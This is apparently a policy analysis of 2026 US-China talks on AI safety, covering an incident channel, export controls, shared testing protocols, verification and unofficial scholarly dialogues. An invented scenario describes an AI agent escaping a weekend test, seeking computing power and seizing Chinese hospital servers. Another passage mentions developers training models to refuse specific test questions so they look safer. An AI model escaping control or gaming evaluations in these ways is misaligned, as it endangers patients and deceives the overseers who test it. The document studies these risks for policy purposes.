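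But a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks as well. The two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and they extended it by only two months. Tariff negotiators are also used to trading concessions, which MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of discussions about safety. Greer's remark suggests that the negotiators kept chips and safety apart in New York, but this may be harder when one side badly wants something.

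### New chip restrictions and "joint guardrails"

On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. American controls already prevented Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but the companies could still rent time on those chips in Southeast Asian data centres and train their models there. The new rules were aimed largely at this renting. Beijing called them "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press article.

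According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the summit that the H200 was still the best Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence. Trump told reporters that he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would not mind if it got none.

China went ahead with the summit anyway. It was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that week and wanted tariff cuts, so it had strong reasons not to cancel. Still, this small test supports McGuire's view that the United States can tighten export controls while talking about safety, as he advises. It is much weaker evidence that pressure produces concessions, because the main AI result Washington claimed, a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions, does not appear in any Chinese text.

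In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) treats these as contrasting approaches. The day after the meeting, Trump said at the White House, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because superintelligence might be "too super". NPR's report, on KJZZ, notes that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

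Trump could oppose worldwide rules and favour an understanding with Xi alone without contradicting himself. It is less clear what he meant by guardrails. He may have meant the military pledge, which Bessent described on television the same day, or the incident channel from September. But "we're going to do" suggests something the two leaders had yet to work out. Until either government publishes a text, the phrase is best read as a statement of intent. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin during the trip. The Korea Times's list of topics from the three leaders' joint statement includes nuclear risk, energy and UN reform, but not AI.

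### The state of the talks in early December

It is uncertain whether the promised November session took place. In September Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen about two months later to discuss AI risks and incident communication. On 10 November he said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He could have meant a working session of officials or only a conversation between the presidents.

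Two articles published after the summit suggest that the presidents' meeting did not count as the session. On 21 November, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that both sides had confirmed the next AI dialogue for the 27th and that their teams had discussed its agenda and participants in several rounds. Three days later, a caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) in the magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November. Only the first article gives the exact date, and neither shows that the dialogue took place. The Associated Press article of 1 December reviews the recent state of US-China relations without mentioning an AI session, but its subject is business, so the omission is only weak evidence that no session took place.

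Nothing public shows that the incident channel works. The September texts contain a promise to establish it. In his November speech Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish a direct channel, and 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reports that he hoped the two countries would build it together. Neither government has published a contact point, a procedure or the result of a test. Officials could be using some temporary arrangement in private, as General Milley did in 2020.

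Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce as topics for the meeting, but not AI. The mood had also worsened since Shenzhen. On 30 November the US government warned American companies that business conditions in China had deteriorated significantly, and Beijing accused it of "malicious smearing". Congress planned to use the annual defence bill that same month to track licensed chips and close loopholes that let Chinese companies use restricted chips through cloud services, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*.

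Miami would be a good place to settle the practical questions about the channel, since the presidents would only need to tell their officials to exchange names and phone numbers. A second round of broad promises would add little.

### What a working channel needs

The first need, which Paul Triolo described to VOA, is a domestic requirement for AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules cover only parts of the problem. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident, and the report does not go to the federal officials who deal with China. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an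 hour. These rules are better suited to revealing harm to a Chinese operator than the escape of an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory.

Companies may also be reluctant to file reports that can be used against them. Bessent reasonably wants AI developers to take responsibility for what their agents do, but a company that expects a lawsuit will want its lawyers to read a warning before it goes out. The two governments could reduce this problem by separating the first notice, which should be fast and factual, from any later decision about blame.

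The two sides also need to agree on when an event is serious enough to report. Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Triolo's trigger would cover an agent that entered a foreign health portal without damaging it, as happened in Australia, but a threshold of serious harm probably would not.

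A low reporting threshold gives earlier warning and lets officials practise on minor cases. It would also produce many more notices, each of which would reveal something about a company's failures to the rival. A high threshold keeps the channel for emergencies, but the people using it then might not know each other. One solution would be to send minor cases in a routine monthly list and reserve the urgent line for incidents that are still doing harm.

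Each government also needs a named office that is open at all hours. The officials publicly named so far are Bessent and He Lifeng, who cannot be on call around the clock. China's foreign ministry has a Coordinator for AI Affairs, Sun Xiaobo, who spoke at a conference on AI and development in August, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). No public document gives that post a role in the channel.

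Choosing an office is difficult because of what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both capitals, the people who know most about testing AI models tend to have little power, and the powerful agencies often lack that knowledge.

Most of the US government's knowledge of frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. Leading American developers voluntarily let it test their models, but it cannot stop a release. It has also been politically weak. In April the White House removed its new head after four days because he had once worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. The National Security Agency has more power and considerable expertise, but it is a spy agency, which makes it an odd choice for contacting Beijing. The Office of the National Cyber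 Director wanted to lead on frontier models, but its main work is defending networks, and Trump replaced its director in November. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff for AI.

China has at least eight bodies with an interest in the subject, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the police, the state security ministry and the military. None has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Newer networks such as the China AI Safety and Development Association have some of the technical knowledge, but they cannot commit the government to anything.

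Asia Society concludes that an endorsement from leaders produces "a channel, not a process" if no agencies are able to act on it. It blames the end of the Geneva dialogue mainly on the generalists who staffed it. That puts too much weight on staffing, because the new administration did not want a safety dialogue, according to Julian Gewirtz. The argument is stronger as a prediction about 2026, because the presidents have approved a channel but the practical arrangements are missing. Triolo would fill the gap with dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulators. He is an honorary fellow at the Asia Society centre that published the analysis, so his agreement with it is not independent confirmation.

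Triolo also thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Technical methods can provide some of this protection. Investigators can convert a suspicious file into a hash, a short code that anyone with the same file can reproduce but that does not reveal the file's contents. If the other country's investigators find the same hash in a laboratory's records, they have a match without either side handing over the file.

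Finally, the channel needs a way to reach the leaders. According to Melanie Sisson, both presidents should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Most incidents should not go that far. A president who is notified about every misbehaving AI agent will soon stop reading the notices, so the office on duty needs a written rule for which incidents to escalate.

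### An illustration: a hospital network goes down

Chan's example of an event that would justify a notice is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The details and times that follow are invented.

An American company is testing an AI agent over a weekend. The agent gets onto the internet, looks for more computing power, and takes over servers belonging to a group of Chinese hospitals. The hospitals lose access to their patient records, so surgeons postpone operations and ambulances go to other hospitals. Nobody at the American company has noticed.

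| Hours after the failure | What happens | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospitals report an attack to the Chinese authorities | A domestic duty to report |
| 5 | Investigators find automated commands coming from a rented server in the United States | Technical staff |
| 6 | Officials decide that the case is serious enough to notify Washington | An agreed threshold |
| 7 | The Chinese office sends a notice | Authority to send it without a new political decision |
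| 8 | The American office confirms receipt and asks the cloud company who rents the server | An office that is open on a Sunday |
| 11 | The cloud company identifies the AI developer | Legal power or willing cooperation |
| 13 | The developer finds matching records and stops the agent | Good records |
| 14 | Washington sends an explanation and instructions for removing what the agent left behind | A route to someone who can approve the reply |

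Here the victim knows about the incident first, and the search begins when the victim asks about it. People usually imagine an incident channel working the other way, with the responsible country warning the victim. If the victim asks a precise question, the company could answer much faster than the nine days OpenAI needed in July, because it would know which server and which hours to examine.

The Chinese notice should contain the time of the failure, the addresses of the servers, hashes of any files the agent left, and a request to stop the agent. It should leave out patient records and any security flaws the hospitals have not yet fixed. The hospitals could not send their records directly to American investigators, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. If nobody has arranged that approval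 in advance, the step listed at hour 7 in the table could easily be delayed until hour 70.

The United States should reply in parts. A confirmation within an hour has no downside and shows Beijing that someone is looking into the incident. It should not include a denial that the US government was involved, since the officer on duty cannot know what American intelligence agencies are doing, and Beijing would not believe her anyway. The later explanation is more valuable because Chinese engineers can check it. If the developer's records match the commands on the hospitals' servers, and the instructions for removing the agent's software work, an accident becomes a more credible explanation.

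It would not be proof, because an intelligence agency could make an attack look like a failed test, and a suspicious official in Beijing would ask why the agent had chosen hospitals. The Chinese government might reasonably ask for more of the developer's records, which the company would want to protect because they describe an unreleased model. That would be a difficult argument, but the hospitals would be working again while the two sides had it.

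The channel would help much less if someone other than the developer were running the agent. If criminals downloaded an American open-weight model and used it from a third country, the developer would have no records to share. Washington could truthfully say only that it did not know who was responsible, and offer to help find out.

Without any channel, Chinese investigators would still find the American server in the fifth hour. They could complain through the embassy or approach the cloud company directly, and might get the same answer in a few days. The danger is that, until then, Chinese leaders would see an intrusion from the United States into hospitals, and their security services would have no innocent explanation for it.

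### What the talks should aim for

The hospital case needs only modest cooperation, and people disagree about whether the two governments should try for more. MacCarthy and Schonander think they should not, at least for now. Their "parallel" exchange would cover a short list of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. The governments could also commit to contacting each other between meetings when something urgent happens, which is a light version of the incident channel.

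Triolo has proposed a "crisis management mechanism" in which the two governments would also define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, the theft of models and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander answered in July that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed to the channel but not to any red lines. A government can accept a threshold for notifying the other side without accepting limits on its own actions. A red line around the theft of models would be especially hard to discuss, because Washington already accuses Chinese companies of copying American ones.

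McGuire has a still more ambitious aim. He wants safety agreements that would probably constrain China's development of AI, in exchange for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He argues that only a limit would prevent a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model for anyone to download, because the company could still do so after attending every exchange of best practices and learning how the Americans test for dangerous abilities.

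The timing favours McGuire's side of the argument. Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to develop into a set of working arrangements. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos on 7 April 2026, so on McGuire's estimate of an eight-month gap, a Chinese model would match its hacking ability in about December, long before a gradual process had built much trust. That estimate may be wrong, and the lag between models is not constant.

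The politics favour the modest plan. Beijing already suspects that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back, and negotiations openly aimed at limiting Chinese AI would confirm that suspicion. Trump does not want limits on American AI, and no one has worked out how to check compliance. McGuire seems to accept much of this in practice. After the September summit, he told a panel that the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He added that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that helps each side interpret the other's behaviour.

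The three proposals therefore conflict less in the short run than their authors' criticisms of each other suggest. All three are compatible with exchanging information about recent incidents, which experts told VOA would be enough to make the November round a success. They differ on what should follow. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines if the experts' meetings go well and after the two sides have regained some trust, while McGuire would rely on pressure.

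An incident channel is the best place to start because each side can notice when the other breaks the agreement. If officials agree on a threshold for reporting and one side then hides a serious accident, the other may well find out, as Hugging Face did. A government that will not report an accident that disables a hospital is unlikely to keep a promise about models that nobody outside its laboratories can see.

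## Which safety methods rivals can share

Nine days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times). In May he had described a more one-sided arrangement. He told CNBC that because the United States was ahead, it could have "wholesome discussions" about AI with China (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He said the plan was to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

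American testers probably have more to teach than Chinese testers. But a good method for testing what a model can do may also help a company improve its products or a state improve its weapons. The US government therefore has to decide which methods it can safely share, and the Chinese government needs a reason to adopt them.

### Four ways cooperation can backfire

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, list four risks that a government takes when it works on AI safety with a rival:

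- **More capable AI everywhere.** Some safety research also improves performance. Developers train models on human ratings of their answers to make them safer, and the same training makes them more useful.
- **A gain for the rival.** The weaker side may learn more from the work than the stronger side does, and so catch up.
- **Exposure of other secrets.** A joint study of how AI might attack a country's networks would need details of those networks.
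- **Sabotage or misuse.** A partner could hide a backdoor in software that the two sides build together, or use shared computers for its own purposes.

Universities and companies already have rules for working with foreign partners, mostly requiring checks on who the partner is and whether an item is on an export control list. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few such rules consider how a particular technology works, so they rate four areas of AI safety against the four risks.

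| Area | More capable AI everywhere | A gain for the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
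| Evaluations (tests of what a model can do) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification research and protocols are the easiest areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they do not advise against trying the other two. They also distinguish collaboration, or working together, from coordination, or working separately toward a common goal. The "parallel" dialogue that MacCarthy and Schonander want is coordination, which avoids most of the risk of sabotage because neither side touches the other's systems.

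The ratings are the judgment of a group of researchers, who did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area. Protocols rate well partly because they record what both sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. A common procedure can still be useful, even if every step in it is public, because officials learn little from comparing the results of two laboratories that test their models in different ways.

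Bessent's "best practices" could belong in the table's row for protocols, if he means procedures for testing, or in its row for evaluations, if he means the tests themselves.

### A shared testing protocol

The two governments could agree on a document of a few pages that would not help anyone build a weapon. It would set out which dangers developers should test for, when to test, what records to keep and what to do if a model scored too high on these tests. It could also define an AI incident. The new incident channel needs such a definition, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest one as a basis for making national reporting systems compatible.

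The first difficulty is deciding how hard testers should try to get the best performance out of a model. Skill at this, which researchers call elicitation, often makes a model perform much better. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A protocol that described the latest elicitation methods would therefore also show its readers how to improve a model.

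A protocol that left out the details of how to test models might not work. For example, it might ask for "reasonable effort" and set a limit of 60 per cent on a series of hacking tasks. An American team could give a model software tools and ten attempts at each task and get a score of 70 per cent, while a Chinese team gave an equally able model no tools and one attempt and got 40. Both would have followed the protocol, but only the American company would delay its release.

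The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on the amount of testing effort, such as the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the hours of expert time, without disclosing how their experts spend those hours. They could then try the protocol on the same open-weight model. The US government's testing centre has already assessed GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Chinese testers could download the same model and publish their own results. A large gap between the scores would show that one team was testing less well, without either team revealing its methods or sharing an unreleased model. The weaker team would also learn that better methods exist, which is a mild form of the risk of revealing capability in the race model.

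### A shared set of dangerous biology questions

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers ask it questions that such a person would need to answer. They compare its replies with those of experts. If China and the United States used the same questions, they could compare models directly, but sharing the questions is much riskier than sharing a protocol.

The main risk of sharing the questions is that they reveal which steps specialists consider difficult, and the answers may explain how to get past those steps. A government that drew on its own biodefence research to write the questions would also reveal something about that research. A lesser risk is that someone trying to build a model for weapons work could use the questions to measure progress.

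Sharing the questions could also make the test unreliable. If they leaked into a model's training data, its score would rise without any change in what it could do. A dishonest developer could also lower a model's score by training it to refuse these specific questions, which would make it look safer than it was.

Even if the two countries exchanged safety tests honestly, the tests might serve different purposes. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that a safety test by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. The test mainly checked whether a model would produce forbidden content. The Biden administration, in its 2023 order on AI, asked whether a model made a weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.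 An open-weight model that refuses every question passes the first kind of test but may fail the second, because a user who downloads it can remove its refusals.

That gap has probably narrowed since the 2024 CAICT test. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Shanghai AI Lab built on global best practices in the tests for extreme risks it published in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

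Each government could keep its questions private and share the list of topics, the method for writing questions and a practice set about harmless organisms. More ambitiously, one side's model could answer the other side's questions inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the score. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes that keep test data private. A Chinese laboratory would still have to trust that the environment was sealed, and American companies design most of the chips that offer this protection.

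On present evidence the two governments should write a protocol together and keep their dangerous questions at home.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States helped a rival with safety by sharing basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks prevent a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Drawing on research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, Bucknall and colleagues say this was possible because both countries could see the benefit of preventing an unauthorised launch, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

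The precedent supports Bessent's idea that the leading country is in a position to teach its rival. American officials had a selfish reason to share nuclear locks, because a missile launched by a rogue Soviet officer would have hit the United States. American officials today have a similar reason to care about safeguards on Chinese models.

But unlike a lock, which did not make a Soviet bomb more powerful, a method for testing AI may well make a Chinese model better. The early locks were also easier to share because they were simple. Engineers built later ones deep into the weapon, so explaining the lock meant explaining the bomb. Washington reportedly declined to help China with locks in the 1990s. When American officials considered offering them to Pakistan after the attacks of September 2001, Pakistani officials reportedly feared a hidden switch that would let the Americans disable their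 weapons. A test of whether a model can design a pathogen is more like the later locks.

The Soviet government also owned all its nuclear weapons and wanted tight control over them. AI models belong to companies, and a company that spends a month testing its model risks a competitor releasing first. Users can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards, whereas the locks on Soviet weapons stayed in place.

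Finally, the Americans were no worse off if Moscow ignored their advice. But American companies that delayed releases because they believed Chinese companies were testing just as carefully would be worse off if they were wrong, so they would want a way to check.

### Checking a claim without learning too much

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as fairly safe because it starts from a claim that both sides already know. An investigator who only has to confirm that a developer trained a model on a particular set of data needs to learn nothing except whether the claim is true, whereas one trying to discover what data the developer used may learn valuable secrets.

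They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed planes over each other's territory with sensors limited to an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much its visitors could see. The treaty also shows that such agreements can break down, since the United States left it in 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

Research on verifying AI is at an early stage. Engineers can prove mathematically that some small programs will behave as specified, but these proofs do not yet work for language models. Researchers are also developing audits whose results an outsider can confirm, and ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would check whether the training described in those records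 could have produced the snapshots.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why small samples can deter cheating. The calculation assumes that nobody can forge a snapshot and, more doubtfully, that the country has declared all its chips. A hidden data centre would defeat it.

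Inspectors could also learn things they were not looking for, such as how a data centre is secured. A verification device that works with any chip might help, because its designers would not need to know how the chip is made. If rivals develop verification technology together, one side might also build in a secret way to pass the check while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is sound advice for software but harder to follow for hardware, because an inspector would have to confirm that the actual chip matched the published design.

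The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a better precedent here than the locks. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but for years Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to detect cheating. In the experiment, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site to find out whether their instruments worked. The treaty entered into force two years later. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar joint test on a few hundred chips before their governments agree to any limits.

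Beijing may be wary of a research project on measurement, but would find it easier to accept if it were not tied to a pause in AI training. Kimmel mentions Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China declare their computing power and pause training by 2029. He points to Beijing's usual suspicion of American limits and its reluctance to offer the openness that arms control needs as obstacles.

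### What negotiators think is possible

Kimmel polled seven former US officials and six people from unofficial talks and AI safety work on whether topics like these would work in real negotiations. The former officials had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Respondents rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

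The two groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable but disagreed about feasibility. Two topics were just above 50 per cent among the former officials. Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding on one of them, nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the other, repairing open-source software, could benefit from a statement of principles, though it would require close cooperation.

The number is so small because the officials had watched talks fail in many ways. Kimmel recalls dialogues that ended after an unrelated crisis, a crisis line that went unused, and a hacking agreement that nobody could enforce. Such failures would threaten talks on almost any topic, however sensible. The people from unofficial talks have less experience of them, because a professor's seminar can continue after a government cancels its meetings.

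The 50 per cent line should not carry much weight. If it corresponds to the middle of the five-point scale, one official changing a rating by one point would move a topic by about four percentage points, so one or two such changes could have put a topic on the other side of the line. The difference between the groups, which appeared on nearly every topic, is better evidence than the exact number of topics that passed.

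When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats from current or near-future models
- controls on what models can do in biology
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

His reasons for the first three are that experts can discuss them in technical terms and that the two governments' interests generally align. Biology is among the most promising subjects here, although a shared set of biology questions is among the riskiest things to exchange. These findings are compatible because officials can discuss which biological tasks a model should refuse, and how a company should check its customers, without showing each other test questions.

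Kimmel took some of his topics from Siddiqui and colleagues, who collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They compared the documents' coverage of each risk and each way of governing AI. They found strong overlap on four subjects: telling users how a system works, making it reliable, consulting many kinds of people, and using AI to improve safety. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities and testing, and weak on privacy and legal liability.

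Software repair does well by both methods. The former officials thought it was one of two feasible topics, and finding flaws in software is a leading example of using AI for safety in the American documents. Another practical advantage is that the two governments need not send the flaws to each other. Each can report them to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and everyone who uses it benefits from the repair.

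But an attacker can use the same discovery until the repair is ready. Chinese rules in force since 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence agencies use some of these reports. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations. Both sides could easily promise to repair software, but the promise would be hard to judge because neither could know which flaws the other had kept secret.

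The document study is now partly out of date, because much of its American evidence comes from Biden's order on AI, which Trump rescinded in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the subjects the two countries agree on aren't necessarily the most valuable to discuss. The countries can easily agree that AI should be reliable, for example, but that is no reason for senior officials to discuss it. Siddiqui and colleagues sensibly suggest leaving reliability to technical standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, so that government talks can concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on keeping them from non-state actors.

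### The bodies that would exchange the methods

The obvious American participant is CAISI, the testing centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which the Trump administration has renamed CAISSI to fit its preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's present tasks, which include leading unclassified tests for risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-release evaluations.

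Because CAISI leads only unclassified tests, its staff could discuss many of their methods with foreigners. But it is a less comfortable partner because it also assesses foreign models for backdoors and "malign foreign influence", and works to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries among the centre's main areas of work. Chinese scientists who explained their testing methods to CAISI could reasonably expect it to use the information in an assessment of China's weaknesses.

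The US AI testing agency's place in the government is also unsettled. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. They were to answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Trump replaced Cairncross the next month. The move could bring the testers closer to decision-makers, but it could also leave the agency with fewer experts to do the testing.

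China's equivalent of an AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, which emerged around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as a bid for inclusion after the international network of safety institutes began without China. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* calls it China's official counterpart to the American and British institutes, though according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, it was at that time a loose network without a secretariat or an executive body.

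Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, nevertheless consider its creation a pivotal moment in how China governs advanced AI. It has technical expertise, but its influence over companies is less certain. Chinese developers renewed a set of safety commitments under its name in July 2025, but an AI Frontiers article noted that DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known developers, was absent. The article also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

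CAISI, the American office, depends on companies' consent, and CnAISDA is a Chinese network that may have no staff to handle correspondence. Because authority over AI is divided in both capitals, it would be more practical for CAISI to meet a particular Chinese institution that runs tests, such as Shanghai AI Lab, than CnAISDA. An official from each government could attend to approve what the scientists exchange.

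### Complaints about copied models

American companies accuse Chinese ones of copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. The copier can open accounts, ask a very large number of questions and keep the replies, all without breaking into the original developer's computers. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, a year later. Developers commonly distill their own models, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

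Ordinary theft, in which someone steals the file containing a model's weights, may be an easier subject for the two governments. Siddiqui and colleagues found that both American and Chinese documents stress the need to prevent it. Criminals who stole a model could harm either country. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common standards for protecting weights, similar to the international encryption standards that countries share while keeping their own keys. A well-designed security system stays secure even if an attacker knows how it works, so such standards need not help Chinese spies steal from American laboratories. They would not stop distillation, though, because the copier only needs to use the model as a customer would.

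Distillation makes joint testing particularly awkward. A thorough tester asks a model thousands of difficult questions, tries to get its best answers and records them all. Someone using distillation to copy a model does much the same, usually on a larger scale. An American company that let a Chinese institute test an unreleased model could not be sure what happened to the answers afterwards. This is another reason for each country to test its own unreleased models and to compare methods only on models that anybody can download.

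Kimmel lists distillation among the complaints of Beijing's critics, along with slow enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking. He thinks the complaints are fair but do not make cooperation on safety hopeless. Copying arguably makes cooperation more urgent. A distilled model can acquire much of the original's ability without its safeguards, so the more Chinese companies copy, the more Americans need Chinese laboratories to test their models well.

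Companies own most of these methods, so persuading diplomats with that argument may not be enough. A developer that believes its Chinese competitors are copying its products can stop sharing its best tests with CAISI if it expects the tests to reach Beijing. Washington could reassure companies by promising to pass on only what they had already published, but Chinese laboratories can already read that.

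## Unofficial talks between scholars and scientists

Two unofficial channels continued while the official talks lapsed. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University bring security experts together to discuss military AI in private. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), senior computer scientists write public statements about extreme risks. Supporters say these discussions helped prepare the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement in Lima. If so, the gap in official talks did less harm than critics suggest, because scholars were doing some of the governments' work.

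### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue works

The dialogue grew out of a July 2019 conference hosted by Tsinghua. After a session on AI, Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, who chaired the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round followed in October, as Xiao Qian recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations between the United States and China?* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for meetings in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. By June 2026 the two teams had held 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), compared with one round between their governments.

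Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the organisers feared an arms race in which neither side knew what the other intended. The teams published nothing for the first few years, and he thinks this privacy and the dinners helped them speak frankly. They also exchanged memos before the early rounds, and he found the most useful were those describing how each side thought AI systems could fail. If a military believes its rival does not understand the dangers, it will expect the rival to rush, and may cut corners to keep up. A memo showing that the rival understands them weakens that excuse. But the memos came from scholars, and the people who buy weapons for either military may think differently.

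Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios the teams discussed. The first were short cases, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and some involved nuclear weapons. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams and dealt with an AI mistake that threatened to widen a conventional war. She wrote her cases so that players could not tell which country had made the mistake. The two sides sometimes took turns proposing scenarios, and she learned something about what the Chinese feared from the ones they proposed.

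Hiding the culprit in the exercises makes frank discussion easier because nobody has to defend their own country. It also removes much of what makes a real accident dangerous, because officials would know which rival was involved and already distrust it. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembers that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. That is encouraging, but the players had little reason to suspect each other, so the exercises are weak evidence of how they would react to a rival's message in a crisis.

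### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The teams also found that they used the same words differently. In August 2024 they published parallel lists of definitions, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). In Munich the following February they exchanged 20 terms about risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The teams chose the terms together but wrote the definitions separately, although people sometimes call the result a common glossary. Separate definitions are probably more useful in a crisis than a vague compromise, because an official can look up what the other side may mean.

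Both lists include "meaningful human control" of weapons, for example. The American experts require operators to decide consciously, with enough information to know that an attack is lawful. The Chinese experts note that the phrase is not an official military term. They take it to mean that a person confirms what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as before a strike. An officer who approved a strike in two seconds, knowing almost nothing about the target, might meet the Chinese definition but would fail the American one.

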